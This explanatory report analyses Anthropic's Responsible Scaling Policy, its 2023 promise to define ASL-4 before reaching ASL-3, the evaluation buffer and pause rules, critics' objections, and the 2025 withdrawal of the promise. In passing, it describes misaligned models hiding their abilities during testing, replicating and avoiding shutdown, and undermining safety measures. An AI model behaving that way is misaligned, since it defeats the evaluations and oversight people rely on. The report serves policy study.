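# Deadlines that AI companies set themselves for defining their next tier of safeguards

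## How a safety framework sets a deadline for its next tier

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states in advance which protective measures it will take once its models can do certain dangerous things. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to its chief executive, Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a policy and took the idea from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its own as voluntary.

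A safety framework sets the deadline for its next tier through if-then rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 that if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The capability that triggers such a rule is called a capability threshold. The required safeguards may cover the model's security, the conditions for releasing it, and evidence about how it will behave. Most frameworks arrange thresholds and safeguards in ascending tiers.

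The highest tiers of a safety framework concern models far beyond anything the company has built. The company can write requirements for these tiers anyway or leave them blank. Some companies leave them blank but promise to define the next one by a stated event or date, which is called a next-tier deadline in this report. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached its third. Anthropic withdrew that promise in March 2025, in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

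### Anthropic's tiers

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) called its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASL) and modeled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

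ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as producing information about bioweapons but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model would count as ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe above what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic set the threshold for self-replication at passing half of a list of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, with one success in ten tries counting as a pass. One sample task was to write a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent across poorly secured machines.

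The ASL-3 safeguards came in two groups. Containment measures applied to merely possessing the model, and Anthropic promised to have them in place before training an ASL-3 model. They were mainly meant to protect the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Hackers and criminal groups should be unlikely to steal the weights, and even a state should be able to do so only at significant expense. Deployment measures applied to any use of the model, inside or outside the company. The central one was a red-teaming test, which the model passed only if world-class experts tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a further commitment to halt development and deployment if the company could not implement the required measures of either kind in time.

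"ASL-3" can therefore stand for a kind of model or for a list of precautions. In a footnote, Anthropic said it intended "ASL-N" to refer primarily to a specific set of safety measures, as a biosafety level does, but allowed "ASL-3 model" as a colloquial term for a model whose abilities call for those measures. By October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defined ASL Standards outright as technical and operational measures. The meaning of the promise about ASL-4 depends on the footnote.

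### Why Anthropic left ASL-4 blank

When Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it explained that it had not yet defined ASL-4 because that level was "too far from present systems". It used the same phrase in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies. This is the premature-planning defense, the argument that detailed safety plans for far more capable AI should wait because nobody yet knows enough to write them well.

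The argument rested partly on a comparison with biology. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, so a laboratory can study what it has to contain, whereas the higher AI levels concern systems that nobody has built. Anthropic expected that definitions of all the future levels, if it wrote them in 2023, "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Amodei added that only the general trend of improvement is predictable, and that it is very hard to foresee when a model will acquire a specific skill, such as the ability to help construct a biological weapon. He compared this to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, like the ability to fire a rocket boost.

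Other reasons concerned the tests and the safeguards. Anthropic warned that a misaligned ASL-4 model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might be aware enough to hide its abilities during testing, and that it could be hard to predict what a large group of models could do together. The company also thought ASL-4 might require proof from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, that the model was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviors. In 2023 that was an unsolved research problem.

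Uncertainty about which dangerous skills will arrive, and in what form, should shrink as developers build stronger models. Anthropic, for example, expected its ideas about ASL-4 to change with practical experience of ASL-2 and ASL-3 models. But reducing uncertainty about how to prove a model safe depends on successful research, so that uncertainty may not shrink when an ASL-3 model appears.

Unlike others who made this defense, Anthropic tied it to a deadline in the same document. On page 14 of version 1.0, published in 2023, it wrote that it was "too early to define" ASL-4 capabilities, containment measures or deployment measures "with any confidence". On page 3, right after the remark about the test of time, it promised to define ASL-4 by a certain point.

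Anthropic's policy closes with a guess at ASL-4, which the company called too speculative to resemble the final version much. An ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in an area like cyberattacks or biological weapons, be able to replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, or massively boost a malicious AI program that got hold of its weights. One possible safeguard was an "affirmative case", an argument with evidence that the model will not try to undermine the company's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Another was security strong enough to make theft prohibitively costly for a state, even one with help from many employees and from the model itself. Anthropic thought this would take new research and several years of advance planning, while it expected the ASL-3 requirements to start to apply within a year or two. If ASL-4 is defined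 only when ASL-3 is reached, those years of planning have to fit between the two levels unless the work starts from the guess. Anthropic said it made the guess so that preparation could begin early.

### The wordings of the promise

Anthropic called its approach "iterative commitments." Version 1.0 states the promise about ASL-4 in three passages and again, briefly, in the chart of the levels. The announcement and Amodei's speech added two more wordings within about six weeks.

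| Passage | What Anthropic promised | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, explanation of the tiers | to "define ASL-4" | "by the time we reach ASL-3" |
| Version 1.0, list of initial commitments | to "define ASL-4 evaluations", and ASL-5 evaluations before training ASL-4 models | "before we first train ASL-3 models" |
| Version 1.0, containment measures for ASL-3 | to "develop a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols" | before first training ASL-3 models |
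| Announcement, 19 September 2023 | to write the ASL-4 measures | before reaching ASL-3 |
| Amodei's speech, 1 November 2023 | to have ASL-4 "rigorously defined" | on reaching ASL-3 |

The two passages in version 1.0 require different amounts of work, and neither mentions safeguards. Defining ASL-4 evaluations means writing tests, while defining ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign protocols means writing down both the threshold and the tests for whether a model is approaching it. The ASL-4 row in version 1.0's chart of the levels contains the same pair.

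The unqualified phrase "define ASL-4" is broader. If ASL-4 is primarily a set of safety measures, as the footnote describes it, then defining ASL-4 should mean writing those measures. The surrounding sentence supports this reading, because it also commits Anthropic to defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, and Anthropic supplied capabilities, containment measures and deployment measures for both. The announcement states more explicitly that the ASL-4 measures were not yet written and that Anthropic committed to writing them before reaching ASL-3.

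The narrow reading still has some support. The item headed "ASL-4 iterative commitment" mentions only evaluations, and the passage in the ASL-3 containment measures that makes the definition a condition for training mentions capabilities and evaluations. Someone used to reading contracts would give these specific clauses priority over the looser sentence in the introduction. I can't judge the text better than the reader can, so a test case may be more useful.

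A company might publish a description of the abilities that would make a model ASL-4, along with tests for them, but leave the security and deployment rules for later. It would then have kept the promise as worded in the list of commitments and the containment measures, but broken it as worded in the announcement. If it published the description without the tests, it would have broken all three versions.

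The wordings also differ on timing. Anthropic explained that "before we first train ASL-3 models" meant it would not continue training past the point at which its ASL-3 evaluations trigger. It deliberately set these warning-sign evaluations to trigger before a model reaches the real threshold. It measured the margin in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model of the same ability would have needed without any improvement in training methods. The evaluations were supposed to trigger about sixfold below the threshold, and Anthropic would run them after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model passes the warning point just after one round of evaluations and the next round comes after a fourfold increase, which leaves a 1.5-fold margin. Amodei put the growth of available computation at eightfold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months and a 1.5-fold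 margin a little over two, and better training methods shorten both.

Under this wording, the definition of ASL-4 was due some months before any model truly had ASL-3 abilities. "By the time we reach ASL-3" is less exact. It could mean the day a model crosses the threshold or, if ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, the day the company puts them into effect. A company that switches on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, before deciding whether its model needs them, has reached ASL-3 in the footnote's sense but perhaps not in the colloquial one. Under version 1.0, Anthropic itself could also conclude that a triggered test had been overly conservative, then build new tests, update the policy and continue training.

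### Writing a requirement, meeting it, and dating it

All of these wordings set a deadline for defining a requirement, not for meeting it. In September 2023, Anthropic had already defined ASL-3 but was still preparing the safeguards, and had until the first ASL-3 model to finish them. It had to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and the ASL-4 safeguards were due later.

Version 1.0 also said that if tests found a model close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level, updated the policy and implemented the containment measures. So even on the narrow reading of the promise, the company had to write the ASL-4 containment measures once a model came near ASL-4. On the wide reading, they were due a whole tier earlier, which would give the company time to prepare them instead of drafting them while a training run was on hold.

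A company can also define a requirement that it does not know how to meet, as Anthropic had done at ASL-3. Its deployed ASL-3 models must never give out information that materially helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even to experts trying to extract it. Amodei said that meeting this requirement would take research breakthroughs but was necessary for safety. This weakens part of the argument that planning for the next tier is premature. Since Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 rule without knowing how to meet it, the unsolved state of interpretability is a weaker reason for not writing an ASL-4 rule than uncertainty about what ASL-4 models will be able to do.

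Finally, a deadline can be tied to a capability or to a calendar date. The ASL-4 promise was tied to a capability. Such a deadline comes sooner if progress is fast and later if it is slow, but outsiders depend on the company's own tests to know when it has arrived. Anthropic's testing schedule in version 1.0 used both kinds, with a promise to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. In an October 2024 review, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates, the company reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval ended. It could not be as exact about the sixfold margin. In one domain it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the margin, its techniques could not predict it confidently, and it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

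By 2026 Anthropic was setting public safety goals with target dates, and its *Previous goals* (2026) lists the ones it has completed or changed. A report on how long to retain customer data had a target of April 1, 2026, and Anthropic finished it on March 29. The company moved the target for the first phase of an experimental security project from May 15 to September 30 so it could put the resources into other security work. Anyone can check whether a company met a fixed date, but the date does not move up if a dangerous model arrives sooner.

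## The case for a deadline in place of a finished plan

Supporters of next-tier deadlines worry that a company will probably get detailed requirements wrong if it writes them years before it can build the models they cover. They also worry that a company that puts off the writing indefinitely may build the models first. A deadline tied to a capability lets the company wait until it knows more but still requires it to finish before the dangerous model exists.

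Anthropic built version 1.0 of its policy on this reasoning. It wanted its next model always to be covered by some set of rules, without having to define every level at the start, and it compared the method to "building the airplane while flying it". The strength of the argument depends on what a company learns by waiting and on what happens if it reaches the deadline with nothing written.

### What a company gains by waiting

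In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic research scientist who had helped draft the company's policy, argued in detail for leaving some requirements open. He distinguished testing whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried (he called this a capabilities evaluation) from testing whether it would ever try (a safety evaluation). He thought developers could already do the first reliably, with careful engineering and some extra training of the model, but that nobody yet knew how to do the second.

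On this view, a company can already write capability thresholds and security rules, but not yet the test that a model capable of taking over should have to pass before the company trains anything stronger. Hubinger wanted companies to admit this by leaving "an explicitly empty hole" in their policies, which they would fill once researchers could check a model by understanding how it works inside.

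One commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, disagreed with *RSPs are pauses done right* and asked companies to define the higher levels immediately. The commenter feared that a company that waits will choose the strictest measures it can manage at the time, whether or not they are enough. Hubinger worried that a requirement of this kind written in 2023 would end up "evaluating the wrong thing", because nobody knew how to measure understanding. A bad test could do harm, since a company that passed it would have permission to continue.

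Leaving the next tier undefined is safe only if companies stop when they reach it. In Hubinger's account, a company whose models might be able to take over would either pass a test of how well it understands them or stop scaling until it could, and would have to move resources from scaling to interpretability. He also assumed that researchers would have worked out the test by the time anyone needed it. He presented this as one way for things to go well, and said he didn't necessarily expect it by default.

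If the research is late, the company has to hold itself back despite commercial pressure. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in training earlier that year, argued in a comment on the post that a company that pauses until it believes its models are safe faces the same competitive pressures that drive scaling. He wanted companies to demonstrate safety to an outside body before they continued.

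Hubinger also argued that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, so they are more likely to accept a safety framework's strictest conditions, which apply only to future models. This is a good reason to commit to a pause early, but it is also a reason to write the strict rules early, because by the time a company writes its ASL-4 rules, the models they restrict and the profits from those models are close.

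ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team that later became METR, advised Anthropic on version 1.0. Its *Responsible scaling practices* called responsible scaling policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major AI catastrophes, and favored policies that would not prevent development when it was safe. The version on METR's own site, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), is more guarded. METR expected widespread adoption of high-quality policies to reduce the risk significantly compared with business as usual, but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

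Paul Christiano also thought, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk by "creating urgency around key protective measures" and by making a pause more likely if the company couldn't implement those measures in time. Anthropic credited Christiano and ARC Evals with developing the framework behind its policy. He didn't regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. The urgency he described comes from the prospect of a pause, so the case for a deadline depends heavily on the pause rule.

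### The pause rule in version 1.0

Anthropic's tests, due after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, could fall in the middle of a training run. What happened after a test triggered depended on how well the company had prepared:

1. If Anthropic had already implemented the containment measures for the next level, it would make sure they were active and continue training.
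2. If it had not, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious or the model really was close to the next level.
3. If the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and update the policy before continuing.
4. If the model was close, it would not resume training until it had defined the next level and implemented the containment measures.
5. If the model had already passed the threshold, it would lock down access to the weights immediately. The chief executive and the head of security would then help decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

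A separate rule covered models that customers were already using. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated one of them, it would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious danger.

The fourth step gives the company a reason to finish writing, because it can't train stronger models until it does. The ASL-4 promise was a condition on training, so a company that kept to version 1.0 and wrote nothing would have to stop when its ASL-3 evaluations triggered. If it wrote only the ASL-4 evaluations, it would have to stop later, when a model triggered them.

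A company that can't afford to pause will look for a way around such a rule. Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause, and to keep its existing models available to partners in the meantime. Any change to the policy needed board approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. But the rule only set a deadline for defining ASL-4 and no minimum standard for the definition, so a weak definition could have ended the pause if the board had approved it.

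Anthropic also left itself an exception for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions after consulting governments. Ordinary competition didn't qualify, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that danger from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

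Commenters in the LessWrong discussion later pointed out that version 2.0 weakened this position. It allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, and Anthropic would add little to the risk. One commenter quoted a podcast interview with Holden Karnofsky, who has promoted these policies as "if-then commitments". He said of a promise to pause regardless of what other companies do, "That was never the intent". If he is right, version 1.0 was stricter on paper than its supporters meant it to be, and the penalty behind the deadline was weaker than it looked.

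### How much room the buffer left

The size of the buffer depended on how Anthropic measured effective compute, which accounts for better training methods as well as the amount of computation used. Anthropic proposed to track it by measuring how models improve with scale, for example through cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a new model's loss matches what the old methods would have achieved with ten times the computation, its effective compute is ten times higher.

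Let W be the effective compute at which a test triggers, so that the danger point is 6W. If a model passes a test just below W, the next test comes just below 4W, which leaves a worst-case margin of 6/4 = 1.5. In general, the worst-case margin is the buffer divided by the testing interval. Anthropic suggested that higher levels might need a test at every doubling, which would leave a margin of 6/2 = 3.

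The margin was supposed to let training continue safely while the evaluators worked. Anthropic warned that serious evaluations could be very time-consuming because they would probably require fine-tuning the model first. At Amodei's growth rate, the margin would last about two months in the worst case, but that rate describes how available computation grows from year to year. A single training run can use up the margin much faster.

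A run that lasts 100 days, uses the same amount of computation every day and ends at 16W would pass W after about six days, 4W after 25 days and 6W after 37.5 days. In the worst case, the evaluators would have 12.5 days to run the test, interpret the results and stop the run.

Errors in the tests use up the same margin. If a test that should trigger at W actually triggers at 1.5W, a model can pass it just below 1.5W and face the next one just below 6W, with no margin left. Version 1.0 acknowledged several ways that tests can underestimate a model's abilities. Training a model to be harmless can make it refuse a task it is able to do, and a model still in training has not yet had the fine-tuning that would bring out its abilities.

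In November 2023, the AI researcher David Krueger made a broader criticism in a comment on Hubinger's post. He pointed out that new techniques for getting more out of models arrive often and unpredictably, and that a system with tools can do much more than the model alone. Hubinger conceded that he had probably been too confident about capability tests, but he still thought the problem was manageable, partly because the gains from such techniques seemed small next to the gains from scaling. As an example, he said that prompting a model to reason step by step didn't help much on most tasks. Developers have since built some of their strongest models around that kind of reasoning.

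It was also unclear how to convert a test score into a factor of six. For self-replication, Anthropic chose a pass rate of 50 percent on its sample tasks and said this conservative threshold implemented the buffer, but it offered no calculation connecting 50 percent to the factor of six.

### Why version 2.0 dropped the buffer

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic had been unable to predict with confidence. The company thought this posed minimal risk at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

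That explanation is in tension with Amodei's point about unpredictable skills, which was part of the reason for leaving ASL-4 blank. A company needs a large margin if skills arrive suddenly, and can more easily write the next tier's rules in advance if they arrive smoothly. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since Anthropic had another year of experience by then and was speaking only about current models. But the company had cited unpredictability when it postponed the rules, and it then cited smooth progress to justify going without a measured margin.

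Anthropic also extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six. It had found that a tight schedule could lead to rushed work, and that a short delay had let its teams get better results. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best one, but it considered the risk of substantially underestimating a model's capabilities low. Six months is a long time at the pace Amodei had described, because eightfold annual growth is about 2.8-fold growth in half a year.

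These changes made the deadline harder to check from outside. Readers had at least known from the sixfold figure how far ahead of the danger point the ASL-4 definition was due. Without it, they had to rely on Anthropic's judgment that its tests would trigger early enough.

### Campos's objection and Hubinger's reply

Simeon Campos argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the whole approach was backwards. Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies, took the nuclear industry as his model. In standard risk management, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable and then shows that its project stays below that level. A company that doesn't understand its system well enough to show this has failed. Campos therefore saw ignorance about future models as a reason not to build them, whereas Anthropic had treated it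 as a reason to write the rules later.

Campos objected that Anthropic's thresholds described capabilities without estimating the probability of harm. US regulators require nuclear reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported estimates above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. The poll was informal, so the numbers are weak evidence, but they show why he thought the period before ASL-4 needed its own risk assessment. He proposed that an independent panel estimate, among other things, the chance of a catastrophic accident before the ASL-4 evaluations triggered.

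Campos didn't discuss the ASL-4 promise directly. He came closest when he answered a defense he expected from supporters, that the policy was only a first version and companies would raise their ambitions over time. He asked for evidence that this had ever happened within five years in any industry. In aviation, he said, it took decades and many crashes. If supporters were counting on accidents to lead to better rules, or on AI progress being slow, he wanted them to say so.

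He also criticized what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company continue if it believes less careful competitors are the greater danger. He argued that every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones, so the exception would leave the rule with no effect. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

Hubinger answered in a comment on Campos's post the next day. He agreed that the current policies were insufficient, but he thought the important question was whether adopting them would make good regulation more or less likely. He thought it would make better rules easier to get later. He suspected that Campos disagreed because he expected AI to advance so quickly that nobody would get another chance to revise the rules. Hubinger found this unlikely, because he expected many more opportunities to regulate AI as it became more important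 to the economy.

In reply, Hubinger defends incomplete policies as a step toward regulation, but doesn't answer Campos's doubt that companies would strengthen their own rules in time, the doubt that matters for a promise to define ASL-4 later. A deadline tied to capability partly answers it, because the deadline arrives sooner if progress is fast. But fast progress also leaves less time for the research that was supposed to improve the later rules.

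## The case that Anthropic rightly replaced its ASL-4 deadline

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy that contained its ASL-4 promise, and in March 2025 it replaced the promise with a commitment to review its capability thresholds. The promise was based on the assumption that dangerous abilities arrive in groups, so that a company reaches one level, defines the next and moves on. Anthropic came to think that these abilities arrive separately.

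### What version 2.0 changed

From version 2.0 on, Anthropic used "ASL" only for sets of precautions. It divided these into a Security Standard, which protects the weights, and a Deployment Standard, which limits misuse, and it could raise one without the other. The company used a separate list of capability thresholds to decide when to raise them.

Anthropic also changed its tests. It now had to make the case that a model was still far from each threshold, rather than wait for the model to pass a test fixed in advance. To do this, it had to identify the most likely ways to cause a catastrophe with the model and show through tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. Researchers also had to try to draw out those skills with the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic couldn't make this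 case, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic called the approach "more flexible and nuanced" in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It borrowed from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic made the change because tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or trigger long before a model is dangerous, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The company had already run into this last problem in the policy's first year, when it replaced the sample autonomy tasks in version 1.0 with tests it thought better. It later acknowledged that the old policy could be read as requiring a formal update for that.

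Anthropic also withdrew one of its two original triggers for ASL-3. In 2023, early signs of self-replication were enough to require ASL-3 safeguards. Thirteen months later the company judged that abilities at that level didn't need those safeguards, and it turned the trigger into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. This is good evidence for the premature-planning defense. Anthropic had written the trigger with outside specialists, for models it thought might be only a year or two away, and still changed its mind. Rules for ASL-4, written at the same time, would probably have fared worse. But Anthropic was judging its own rule, and the correction relaxed its obligations.

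In its list of commitments, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 evaluations one tier ahead. But by October 2024 its policy no longer specified the ASL-3 evaluations, so Anthropic had little reason to specify the ASL-4 ones there.

### The deadline that survived in version 2.0

None of the eleven entries in the changelog for version 2.0 mentions the ASL-4 promise, so the changelog alone doesn't show whether the promise still stood. In the body of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it was working on the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and would add them to the policy. It also promised to assess any model that passed the ASL-3 thresholds against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it. Anthropic therefore had to define the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying its first such model.

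So version 2.0 still contained a narrower next-tier deadline. Anthropic now had to define only thresholds, and it warned that these might not cover every risk because it would prioritize abilities likely to appear early. Version 1.0 had tied the deadline to training, but the clearest statement of it in version 2.0 tied it to deployment. Another passage made the same assessment a condition for training models above the threshold too, so a strict reader could still apply the deadline to training. Version 2.0 also had no equivalent of version 1.0's promise to define ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models.

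Anthropic set a second deadline, for AI research, that covered safeguards. The threshold was the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work or to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic listed minimum safeguards for this threshold and promised to specify them more precisely when a model reached an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model would reach this checkpoint well before it could replace a researcher, so the more precise specification was due early, as it had been under the widest reading of the 2023 promise.

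### Why Anthropic thinks thresholds don't come in levels

Version 2.1 took effect on March 31, 2025. In its changelog, Anthropic said it had decided "not to maintain" the commitment to define each level's evaluations by the time it developed models of the level below. The wording suggests that the company had regarded the commitment as still in force. Anthropic explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the commitment would add unnecessary complexity.

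The same version listed four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D). Each threshold had its own combination of safeguards.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Security Standard | Deployment Standard | Affirmative case about misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | Not listed |
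| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state program that already has experts | ASL-4 (expected) | ASL-4 (expected) | Not listed |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 | No increase listed | Required |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute | At least ASL-4 | No increase listed | Expected |

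A model that is excellent at programming and running experiments but poor at biology might cross AI R&D-4 without giving a novice any real help with a weapon. Anthropic would then have to protect the weights more strongly and argue that the model won't pursue goals of its own, but it wouldn't need the filters and expert testing that guard against misuse by customers. A model that knows a great deal of biology but loses track of long projects might cross only CBRN-3. Anthropic would then need the misuse protections but not the argument about goals.

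Under the 2023 promise, either model could have required Anthropic to define all of ASL-4. For the programming model, that would include tests of whether it could help a state weapons program, even though it can't help an amateur. Anthropic's researchers could better use that time to work out what to do about AI R&D-5, the threshold this model is approaching.

The numbered levels also line up poorly. AI R&D-4 calls for ASL-3 security, while CBRN-4 is expected to call for ASL-4 security. The thresholds need different kinds of measurement, too. For CBRN-4, Anthropic asks whether a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team with the model's help. For AI R&D-5, it looks at how fast the whole field is progressing. It estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of 4.2-fold growth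 in training compute, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements made after training. A model would cross the threshold if the field made, or seemed about to make, two years of such progress in one, or roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35). No single set of tests could show that a model was close to "ASL-4" in both senses.

Anthropic's revisions support the argument. Version 2.0 had a single AI research threshold, which a model could cross either by replacing a junior researcher or by causing dramatic acceleration. When the company wrote out the safeguards in more detail for version 2.1, it split that threshold in two because the abilities called for different levels of security.

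This shows that the steps in one domain don't match those in another. But Anthropic still numbers successive steps within each domain, and it could have kept a deadline for each one with little added complexity, for example by promising to define CBRN-4 before any model reached CBRN-3.

The argument also doesn't justify dropping the broadest version of the promise. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it committed to writing the ASL-4 measures. It still groups safeguards into levels, such as the ASL-3 and ASL-4 Security Standards, and mismatched thresholds don't prevent it from writing the ASL-4 standard. In the changelog, Anthropic described the dropped commitment as one about evaluations and gave no reason for no longer writing the measures a tier ahead.

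In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic said specific lists of controls for future levels had proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its systems, and which attackers the argument should cover. The company admits that this approach has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment.

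### How the replacement duty works

Under version 2.1, Anthropic would go through these steps:

1. It runs a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in techniques such as fine-tuning.
2. If it can't show that the model is far enough below a threshold, it upgrades the model to the safeguards for that threshold.
3. In parallel, it reconsiders its whole list of thresholds and adds any for which the new safeguards would be insufficient.
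4. It tests the model against those higher thresholds and may deploy it only if the model is far enough below them.

In a separate sentence, Anthropic said it would describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and in any case before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model sets off the ASL-3 evaluations | Anthropic upgrades a model's safeguards |
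| What is due | A definition of ASL-4 capabilities and tests for warning signs; in the announcement, the ASL-4 measures too | Any missing threshold that the new safeguards wouldn't cover |
| Order of events | Anthropic writes the definition, then continues training | Anthropic reviews the thresholds while it upgrades, then deploys |
| Latest date for the next tier's safeguards | Before training resumes on a model close to ASL-4; in the announcement, before reaching ASL-3 | Before training or deploying a model that reaches the threshold |

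The new trigger is easier to identify than "reaching ASL-3" because an upgrade happens on a particular day. It also applies when the company upgrades only as a precaution. This matters because Anthropic expected a possibly long period in which it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold but had no proof that the model was close.

The new duty also handles sudden jumps better. Under both version 2.0 and version 2.1, a model could move up two standards at once, for example from ASL-2 to ASL-4 in one domain. A promise to define ASL-4 on reaching ASL-3 would not produce a definition before such a jump. Version 2.1 sets a deadline for every threshold, however a model reaches it.

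Reviewing the whole list could also catch dangers that a company working on the next level might overlook. In March 2025, Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, though it had put them on a list of abilities to investigate. It considered the risks of highly persuasive models too poorly understood to include in its commitments. If it raised a model's safeguards because of the model's biology skills, it would still have to ask whether another ability, such as hacking, might need even stronger ones.

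### What Anthropic no longer had to do

The review can end without any change to the policy. Anthropic must add thresholds only if some are missing, and version 2.1 already contained CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, so the next time it upgraded a model it could decide that the list was complete. Version 1.0 required it to write a definition of ASL-4 and the tests to go with it. Version 2.1 still requires Anthropic to run tests for the higher thresholds before deployment, but the company doesn't have to write them into its policy beforehand. Outsiders may learn what the tests were only when they read the results.

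The larger loss is time to prepare safeguards. For CBRN-4, Anthropic said only that it expected to need the ASL-4 standards and planned to say more about them in a future update, but it gave no date. Suppose a company's model crosses CBRN-3 today and, eighteen months from now, it starts training a model that will cross CBRN-4. Under the 2023 announcement, the company would have written the ASL-4 measures by today and have eighteen months to build them. Under version 2.1, it could wait until the last month to write them.

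Anthropic's general commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards still gives it a reason to start sooner, but outsiders cannot check whether it has. The company may also miss the date by accident. It learns what a model can do by testing it, so it may discover that a model has crossed CBRN-4 only after training it, when the description is already overdue. Version 1.0 had a safety buffer and warning-sign tests that were meant to prevent this, while version 2.1 relies on informal forecasts.

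How much this loss matters depends on whether rules written a tier ahead would be useful. Later events give some support to Anthropic's doubts about writing them. It wrote its AI research threshold in October 2024, split it in March 2025 and revised it again in April and July 2026. In July 2026 it said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Safeguards designed around the first wording might have protected against the wrong thing.

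Anthropic could revise the threshold only because it had written one. Each version gave outsiders something to criticize and Anthropic's staff something to test against, and the revisions took a few paragraphs in a changelog. Version 1.0 included a process for updating existing levels, and Anthropic had never promised that its first definition of ASL-4 would be the last.

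## The case that Anthropic moved the deadline as it fell due

On May 22, 2025, 52 days after Anthropic dropped its promise about ASL-4, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Critics concluded that Anthropic had kept the promise while it required nothing of the company and withdrew it just before it applied.

The deadline may have been closer than the dates suggest. Under the stricter wording of the promise (Anthropic, 2023), the ASL-4 evaluations were due during training, well before a release. Anthropic was probably already training Opus 4 at the end of March, given how long it takes to train and test a large model. The evaluations may have been due within weeks of the change, or may already have been late.

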